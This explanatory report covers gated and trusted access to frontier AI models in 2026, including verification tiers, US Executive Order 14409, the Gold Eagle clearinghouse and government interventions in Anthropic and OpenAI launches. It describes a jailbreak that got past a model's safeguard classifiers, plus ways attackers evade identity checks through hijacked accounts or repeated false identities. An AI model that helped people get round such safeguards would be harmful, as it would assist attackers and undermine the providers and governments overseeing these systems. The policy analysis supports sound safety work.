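# Government-gated and trusted access to frontier AI in cybersecurity, biology and engineering

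## What is gated access to AI, and why does it exist?

Gated access to AI means that a provider reserves a model's most sensitive abilities for users it has vetted, sometimes together with a government. It applies mainly to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The practice spread quickly in 2026. In February, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened a vetting scheme for cybersecurity work. In April, its competitor Anthropic announced a model that it did not plan to release to the general public. In June, a US presidential order set out how the federal government could help choose who gets some models first.

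Gated access builds on an idea that is a few years older. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described an arrangement in which a developer keeps an AI system on its own servers and lets people use it through a cloud service instead of giving them the software. The developer can then limit what users do with the system, and users cannot remove the limits. Developers have no such control over an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without permission. Gated access adds terms that depend on who the user is.

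### Dual-use capability

Providers gate some AI abilities because the same ability can be used to protect people or harm them. Export law has long called items with this kind of double use "dual-use". The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, defines a dual-use item under its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) as one with civil applications as well as military, terrorist or weapons-of-mass-destruction applications (*"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*). In AI, a dual-use capability is one that serves both attack and protective or scientific work.

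Software flaws are the clearest case. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a scheme giving selected defenders a model called Claude Mythos Preview, reported that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Many firewalls run on this operating system, which has a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to that machine. Anthropic told the maintainers, who fixed it. A criminal would have done the same analysis to find the flaw and acted differently only afterwards.

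In biology, one example is designing a viral sequence. Gene therapies often use small viruses called adeno-associated viruses to carry a gene into a patient's cells. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell. Its strongest models did this better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for it. Drug developers want this skill, but Anthropic warned that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result is better read as an early sign than as proof that a model can design a pathogen.

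An example from engineering is the "hot section" of a jet engine, where burning gas drives the turbine. The Department of Commerce's *Significant Items; Hot Section Technology* (2003) explains that the United States controls this technology even for commercial aircraft because its spread could upset the military balance in a region. An AI model that helps an engineer simulate the cooling of an airliner's turbine blade draws on knowledge that also applies to fighter engines. The control allows exports under licence. In fiscal year 2002, the department approved 112 licences in the category that includes hot section technology and denied none.

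### What providers restrict, and for whom

A provider can withhold the model itself. For instance, OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to organisations that have received separate approval.

A developer can also sell one model with different safeguards around it. The usual tool is a safeguard classifier, a separate system that screens requests and answers and blocks or reroutes those in sensitive fields. In June 2026 Anthropic launched the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders. On Fable 5, classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to an older and weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so most customers would hardly have noticed, though anyone using the model for biology would have noticed right away.

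The remaining way to restrict access is by date. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary framework under which the government may get a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, who also get it early. A trusted partner is an organisation given early or restricted access to a frontier model, chosen by the provider, the US government or both. A restriction by date expires on its own. For example, one developer released new models to a small group first, at the government's request, and promised broader availability within weeks, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

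Put together, these restrictions form a ladder.

| Rung | What the user has to show | What the user typically gets |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer tier | An account and, for a subscription, a payment | General models with standard safeguards |
| Ordinary business contract | A contract or billing details | General models with standard safeguards, plus business features |
| Verified user | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Fewer refusals on some models |
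| Restricted partner | Detailed evidence of expertise, authority and internal security | Specialised models or the loosest safeguards, sometimes early |

The general tier covers consumer accounts and ordinary business contracts, including the standard API, which lets a customer's own software call the model. All access above this tier belongs to a trusted access programme, in which a provider gives verified users a more capable model or looser safeguards in a sensitive field.

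A large contract does not by itself qualify a company for a higher tier of access. OpenAI says, "A commercial agreement or purchase alone does not guarantee access." Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a freelance researcher on an individual subscription can gain the lowest trusted tier by proving who they are and describing their security work, while a bank with an enterprise contract stays on standard safeguards if it never applies. Anthropic does, however, exclude users of its free plan from the programme, and it opens the two higher tiers only to organisations with an enterprise or API account. Approval for one of a customer's accounts does not carry over to the others, and on most products an administrator must still switch on the approved access for particular staff.

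### From judging the request to judging the requester

Earlier safeguards relied mainly on the content of a request. Developers trained models to refuse dangerous questions, and classifiers caught some of the ones the models did not refuse. This works when the text reveals the user's purpose, but in dual-use fields the text often does not. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might send this request before fixing a product, and a thief could send the same request about code copied from someone else.

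Wybitul (2025) makes the general argument for gated access in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. Whether it is harmless to answer a question, such as which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, depends on who is asking and why. A system that lacks this information will refuse some legitimate users and help some attackers. Asking for context in the chat does not solve the problem, because anyone can claim to work in a vaccine laboratory. Attackers can also split a plainly harmful project into harmless-looking questions that each pass the filter.

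Wybitul proposes gathering evidence that is hard to fake. The provider sorts sensitive knowledge into categories and assigns each a credential, such as an identity check for moderate risk or a biosafety certificate for high risk. When an answer falls into a category, the system checks whether the user holds the credential, then answers, logs the exchange for review, or refuses. He says ordinary identity checks cost under $2 per user.

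Verification gives legitimate users a new way to get access if the provider previously refused everyone, but it adds an obstacle for them if the provider previously answered everyone. Wybitul argues that this obstacle would be small even in a crude system, because requiring verification for every pathogen-related question would affect only about 0.85% of all queries. But it could affect nearly all of a virologist's queries. Wybitul's scheme was also a proposal that had not been tested.

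Providers adopted much the same reasoning within a year. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user and the evidence that they can be trusted. Two days later, the company's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) condensed this into the rule that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

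### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 people send a model the same request to analyse a software flaw, and 100 of them are attackers. A filter that checks only the text must accept or refuse all the requests. An identity check might clear 90% of legitimate users but only 5% of attackers, so the model could treat the two groups differently.

| Policy | Legitimate users served | Attackers served |
|---|---|---|
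| Text filter, serve all | 99,900 | 100 |
| Text filter, refuse all | 0 | 0 |
| Identity check | 89,910 | 5 |

The check stops 95 attackers who would get in if everyone were served, but it also turns away 9,990 legitimate users. Refusing everyone would stop the 5 attackers who still get in, but it would also turn away the 89,910 legitimate users who pass the check. Of the 10,085 requests the check rejects, 95 come from attackers, which is less than 1%. Failing a check is therefore very weak evidence of bad intent, because attackers are a small share of all who ask (the base rate).

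The example assumes that each attacker uses their own name, tries once, and faces a check that works 95% of the time. If 20 of the 100 attackers instead take over accounts that have already passed, all 20 get through, along with 5% of the other 80. The total rises from 5 to 24, even though the check is unchanged. When OpenAI began verifying organisations that use its API, an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that criminals can break into a machine that is logging in and hijack its credentials. Repeated attempts also let more attackers through. An attacker who could return with a new false identity each time, with a 5% chance on every try, would more likely than not get in within 14 tries.

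*BioTIER* (2026), which presents a set of test questions for measuring how AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, lists problems with gated access, including shared credentials, spoofing and the difficulty of verifying intent as well as identity. A qualified scientist with a grudge, for example, can pass every identity check without lying about who they are.

Harm also depends on the kind of attack, not only on how many attackers the model helps. Cutting that number from 100 to 5 is a large gain against routine online fraud, where damage grows with the number of criminals, but 5 may be too many when one success could be catastrophic, as with a pathogen. The other 95 may also turn to another model.

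Providers accept that vetting users will not stop all misuse. OpenAI writes in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work alongside its other safeguards. It has also required individual members to log in with a passkey tied to a physical device since 1 September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. This stops an intruder who has only a stolen password, but it does less against one who already controls the machine on which the user has logged in, which is the case the analyst described. To detect that kind of intruder, a provider has to monitor how people use an account after approval, so Anthropic makes data retention a general condition of its programme, with some exemptions.

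### Deemed exports, clearances and other kinds of status

Providers check a user's identity and purpose. Under American export law, nationality matters too. The law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) explain that the release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The employer needs a licence if sending the same technology to that country would need one.

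Suppose a French engineer works in Ohio on a temporary visa, and a colleague shows her controlled design data for the hot section of a commercial jet engine. US law treats this as an export to France, known as a deemed export. Hot section technology requires a licence for every destination except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, according to the rule text in CustomsMobile's *Significant items*, so the company would normally need a licence before the colleague shared the data. This particular rule would not require one if the engineer were Canadian. The deemed export rules also do not apply to someone with a green card, the US permit for permanent residence.

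Whether using an AI model counts as such a release is a newer and disputed question. The Bureau's definition covers "technology" and "source code", and someone typing questions into a chat window receives neither the model's parameters nor its code. According to Mayer Brown, industry had relied on three of the Bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, for the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the opposite position in a letter to Anthropic about two of its models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that, under the department's position, a company could make a deemed export when its foreign employees use a controlled model, even indirectly through an internal tool.

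Export licences are also easy to confuse with several kinds of official approval described in terms of trust. A personal security clearance, for example, is a government's decision that a named individual may see classified information. It does not apply to the employer's account with an AI provider, so a cleared analyst whose company has never applied to a trusted access programme gets the same refusals as anyone else.

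An authorisation to sell to government applies to a product. The main American example for cloud services is FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which covers only services that federal agencies use. FedRAMP calls a listing in its marketplace a company's "one credential" for selling secure cloud services to those agencies. A company with that listing has shown that agencies can entrust data to its service, but not that its staff should have a model that writes working attacks.

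Trusted-partner status for AI is granted to an organisation for particular models, and other approvals help only slightly in getting it. A penetration-testing firm, which breaks into clients' systems with their permission to find weaknesses, can support its application to Anthropic with a FedRAMP accreditation, but only the kind given to firms that assess other companies' cloud services. The status is also easier to lose than a licence, because Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw it at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies.

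## What does the US order on frontier models say, and which agencies carry it out?

Executive Order 14409 is the main US government document on early access to frontier models. President Donald Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, after withdrawing a more ambitious draft, according to Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The order sets up a voluntary review of powerful AI models before release. It also sets up a clearinghouse, since named Gold Eagle, for software flaws that AI tools find.

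The order is public, but much of what agencies have done under it is not. Most accounts of how the review works come from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. The official evidence is mainly statements by named officials and a list of withheld documents that the government drew up after a nonprofit sued it.

### Which models the order covers

Section 3(a), as printed in the Federal Register, puts the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of testing. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps defend military networks, while CISA helps defend civilian ones. The three agencies had until 1 August to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination"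 after consulting other officials.

Read literally, this phrase gives the director the power to set the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) describes a broader power, in which the director also decides which systems meet it. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, but the order has no procedure for disputing the answer, and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected that developers cannot refuse the label, even though they can refuse to hand over a model (Breaking Defense, 2026). Under the order alone, though, the label does not oblige the developer to do anything.

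The threshold depends only on cyber capability, so the order sets no gate for biology or engineering. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, as would one that excelled only at simulating jet engines. A general-purpose model that was good enough at hacking would come under review, and the government would then have access to its other abilities too, but the order does not call for testing them.

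### Who gets a model, and when

Section 3(b) lets developers give the government a covered model early, for up to 30 days, though a developer could offer only two. This period runs up to the date when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The order does not say how long the banks have the model before the public gets it, so that could be a day or months.

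The developer and the government can choose the partners together. The stated aim is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking. The order gives no criteria for choosing partners, such as an organisation's size, nationality or security record, and no way to apply.

Section 2(c) has CISA issue directives and guidance to help public bodies and infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples, but it does not promise them access or set aside money for it. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear how the government would pay for more tools for states and local authorities.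 The government has also withheld the partners' names, so outsiders cannot check whether they include any community banks.

### What the order leaves out

Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 may be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release an AI model. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, contrasts this with the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach". The order does not require developers to show a covered model to the government before releasing it, and it does not let reviewers block a model that worries them.

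Section 5(a) leaves agencies' other powers intact. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this amounted to a threat against every other developer and made the review voluntary "in name only". The order's wording supports the administration's description of the review as voluntary, but the think tank's argument is about what developers now expect to happen if they refuse.

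The Congressional Research Service saw weaknesses in a voluntary system, even one that puts nobody under pressure. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The government would also collect sensitive details about the models and store them in its own systems, which could attract hackers.

Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A hospital could not use the order to sue for early access, and a developer could not use it to challenge an NSA finding. People can still sue under other laws, as the nonprofit Protect Democracy did in September when it sought documents under the Freedom of Information Act.

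### Which agency does what

The order divides the work as follows.

| Body | Role in the text of the order |
|---|---|
| NSA | Helps design the tests and the voluntary framework; its director makes the determination on covered models |
| Treasury | Helps design the tests and the framework; leads the clearinghouse |
| CISA | Helps design the tests and the framework; issues directives to civilian agencies; helps smaller operators get tools |
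| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) | Its director advises on the tests, the framework and the clearinghouse |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Its head, as the president's science adviser, advises on the tests and the framework |
| Commerce | Advises on the tests and the framework through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |

ONCD, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, seems to matter more in practice than this suggests. The best evidence is the government's list of withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. In 28 of those records, nearly all of them emails, the government tells AI developers which trusted partners it has cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials drew the names from confidential customer lists that ONCD had received.

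The first of these records dates from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the finished framework. Officials were therefore clearing partners before they had final rules. They also had until August to set the threshold, so they may have first called the earliest models "covered" when they compiled the list in October.

Government officials reportedly disagree about who should lead. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* cites unnamed sources who described a clash between National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Cairncross reportedly thought Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokeswoman said on the record that the two were "working closely together".

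### CAISI and its testing agreements

The Commerce Department was testing AI models well before the order. Its testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements gave NIST access to the companies' major new models before and after public release, but did not provide for public reporting of the tests.

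The two companies later renegotiated their agreements, and more companies signed up in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The agreements cover testing and joint research, while the order also covers which customers get a model first. The order does not mention CAISI.

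CAISI published some findings, including security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June, officials told it to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo relayed. If those sources were right, the public lost a source of test results as the government began to rely on secret ones. Senator Ted Budd responded on 26 June in a letter, posted by the U.S. Senate (2026), to ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the administration to let CAISI keep working alongside it and publish where possible, because outside researchers build on such findings.

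### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse handles software flaws, whether a model or a person finds them. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. Treasury manages it, with help from CISA and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) traces it to section 2(d) of the order, which gave the agencies 30 days to form it.

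Gold Eagle is meant to handle a large number of reports about software flaws. AI tools can find flaws faster than people can fix them, and several teams may scan the same program and report the same flaw. As the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), Gold Eagle takes in reports of flaws found with AI, checks that they are real, removes duplicates and works out which are most urgent. It then passes them to software makers through VINCE, an online platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used for this purpose. Software makers, infrastructure operators and government agencies receive confirmed information about the flaws and how to fix them.

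Suppose a water utility uses an AI tool to scan its control software and finds a flaw that a bank has already reported. Gold Eagle would combine the two reports and send a single one to the manufacturer. The utility would eventually get a fix, but under the order, reporting the flaw would not give it access to a frontier model or make it a trusted partner. Someone who finds a flaw without AI should still report it directly through VINCE, and an organisation under attack should still use the usual incident-reporting channels.

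Gold Eagle depends on models that most people cannot use. A senior official told reporters on background that the government would use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. A closed model is one whose developer does not release its parameters.

The White House said at launch that Gold Eagle was already taking in and ranking flaws, but it did not say how many had been fixed. A 2015 law that shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) quotes an unnamed senior official as saying that without a renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". According to the Congressional Research Service, Treasury's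 2027 budget request did not include money specifically for the clearinghouse.

### The unpublished framework

The order left the details of model review to a voluntary framework, due by 1 August. On 3 August an official said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The government's list of withheld records later gave its title as "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", its date as 31 July and its length as seven pages.

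Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework and sent back edits in late July. On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished version with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three unnamed sources who said the White House did not plan to publish the framework.

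Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of the contents and relies on unnamed people briefed on the meetings. The table compares their account with what is official.

| Question | Order or other official record | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Models above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
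| At what stage does the government see a model? | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | As close to public release as possible |
| Who reviews it? | No reviewer named, though the NSA's director makes the determination on covered models | Officials from several offices |
| How do reviewers protect it? | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, with no details | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
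| Who are the partners? | Names withheld | Unclear, including whether any foreign government qualifies |

If these sources are right, the framework leaves out open-weight models, although the order refers simply to "AI models". A developer can't reserve a model for selected partners after publishing its parameters, but the government could still test it before publication. Nolan pointed out that the exclusion seems to cover the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

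Observers disagreed about how the exclusion would affect companies that make open models. According to Nolan, some said it could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. Others argued that it might push customers towards "government-approved" closed models. Companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models. The administration does want American open models to spread, as Cairncross said at a security conference on the day the White House told developers about the exclusion, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

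The reported limit on "employees" is ambiguous. Nolan took it to mean the developer's own staff, who would then have less access to their company's new model while the government examined it. That would be a significant change, since developers often use unreleased models internally. But the word might also refer to government employees, and the text is needed to settle this.

### From late August to December

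"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said publicly on 27 August, according to Defense One. He added that the agency would use that access. He did not say which companies were involved or whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. He also did not specify the kind of access, which could mean testing a model's dangers, using it through the company's own service or installing a copy on government computers.

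The difference matters because the NSA uses these models as well as judging them. Unnamed officials told the New York Times that the agency was already trying out a version of Mythos on US military networks and testing how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A presidential memorandum of 5 June requires national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The order calls for rules on how the government may use a model it receives for review, so whether the NSA could use such a model in its own operations probably depends on the unpublished framework.

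In August a group of senators wrote a letter asking for an unclassified explanation of the administration's policy within 30 days (U.S. Senate, 2026). Protect Democracy sued ONCD, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, Commerce and Treasury on 1 September, arguing that the framework should be public because the order classifies only the benchmarking (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The order does classify only the benchmarking, but it does not require anyone to publish the framework, and officials can classify documents on other grounds.

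In October the president used social media to announce a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", which will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). This is odd, because the order relies on CISA to reach those same infrastructure operators. The announcement did not change the order, so CISA keeps its formal duties, but companies now have one more government body to deal with.

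On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them on grounds including national security and commercial confidentiality. The administration did this despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The only record the government cited for the programme's legal authority was a draft executive order from 24 May, which it also withheld. The published order cites no particular statute, only the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States".

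As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may withhold the records. No release of the framework had been reported by early December 2026.

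## How has the government used its power over access in practice?

Executive Order 14409 lets developers decide whether to show the government a model before release. Within a month of the signing, however, officials had intervened in launches by Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models already in use, and the White House asked OpenAI to withhold a new one from most of its customers. Officials were improvising in both cases, because agencies had not yet finished the tests and framework that the order called for.

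### Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, British government testers and private organisations had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

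Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round those safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both this account and Anthropic's, which differs on how serious the weakness was.

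A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. American customers could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

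Officials may have wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they did, and that they chose export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. It cites an unnamed official who told Axios that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own security. The remark fits that reading, but it is one anonymous comment, and the letter restricted access only for foreign nationals.

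The two sides also described the jailbreak differently. Sacks said it could make a "cyber weapon" work. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. This turned up some minor vulnerabilities and, in one case, code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

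But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a commercial interest in that conclusion. Officials may also have feared that a variation on the technique would unlock something worse. In late July, Rasser still found it unclear what Amazon had claimed and whether anyone independent had checked it.

### How the two models came back

Access returned in stages. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Lutnick met Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown and wrote to him on 26 June that Mythos 5 could go to "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic described the partners as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and later specified that they were US organisations, but did not say how many there were. Earlier in June, about 200 firms had access to a Mythos model through Glasswing.

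On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days, and the public had been without Fable 5 for about 19.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new safeguard classifier for Fable 5 that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the settlement left users with more false refusals. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought well of the safeguards the department had treated as inadequate.

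Anthropic also made promises about future models. It undertook to:

- give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security;
- tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- provide staff and computing power for government testing and research.

In a letter seen by Reuters and described by DW, Lutnick linked the end of the controls to commitments from Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic had already been working with government testers, but it made this expanded offer while negotiating over a ban on its best models.

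The government still had influence over Mythos 5 after the controls ended. On the day they ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials on access for the remaining Glasswing partners, both American and foreign, although it no longer needed a licence to supply any of them.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launch. It thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. The request to limit the release came from ONCD, the White House cyber office, and from the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

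Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff about the plan on 24 June. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to The Information. The preview opened to about 20 companies on 26 June. It covered all three versions of the model, including Luna, the cheapest, although the worries about hacking centred on Sol, the most powerful.

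The model's skill at hacking prompted the request. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" ability. OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy.

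OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote in its launch announcement that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. Altman was blunter on social media, saying that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", as teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access* reported.

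During the preview, CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the model to everyone the next day. Altman had said the company planned an open launch on 26 June, so the request delayed general access by 13 days.

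### Was OpenAI's cooperation voluntary?

The White House rejected the phrase "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that the timing and scope of releases were up to the companies. OpenAI also described the arrangement as voluntary. It said it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, a milder word than the "approving" in Altman's memo. According to Roytburg and Nolan, the company said it sent names and the government gave feedback.

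Both descriptions can be true if OpenAI could have ignored the feedback. No law required it to send the names, and officials did not use export controls against GPT-5.6. But the company made its decision less than two weeks after Anthropic's models had disappeared from the market. Lutnick had also phoned Altman to warn him not to release the model publicly without approval from government agencies, according to unnamed sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*. Another source gave Axios a milder account, saying Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

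The government's list of withheld records supports Altman's wording. The list refers to partners the government had cleared, and its earliest entry dates from the day of Altman's memo. Officials seem to have approved customers, though they may not have claimed a power to approve the release itself.

Critics of the process focused on its lack of rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the system was "informal" and had no consistent rules. OpenAI's would-be customers had neither the published criteria nor the way to appeal that a formal licence would at least provide.

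### CNBC's report on partner lists

On 17 July, CNBC cited two unnamed people as saying that officials planned to make this kind of approval routine (reposted in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the members of their own schemes, Glasswing and Daybreak. One of the sources said future rollouts would need the government's explicit approval of the partners involved. A White House official repeated that the government did not approve releases and that any meetings or testing were voluntary.

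CNBC also reported that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws would let the White House decide which companies could use new models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* built on this claim, describing Gold Eagle as close to a gate for new models. The claim rests on a single anonymous source and does not match what the government has published about the clearinghouse. The withheld records support CNBC's broader report that the government was vetting partners, but they suggest that approval ran through ONCD rather than Gold Eagle.

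Competition also gave the White House a reason to keep any checks short. On the day of CNBC's report, Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic a month earlier, now warned that the United States would lose the AI race if "we bog ourselves down".

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next major release, Astra, was more capable at hacking than GPT-5.6, but OpenAI itself decided on the known delay. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI slowed Astra's development while it added testing and security. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, according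 to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

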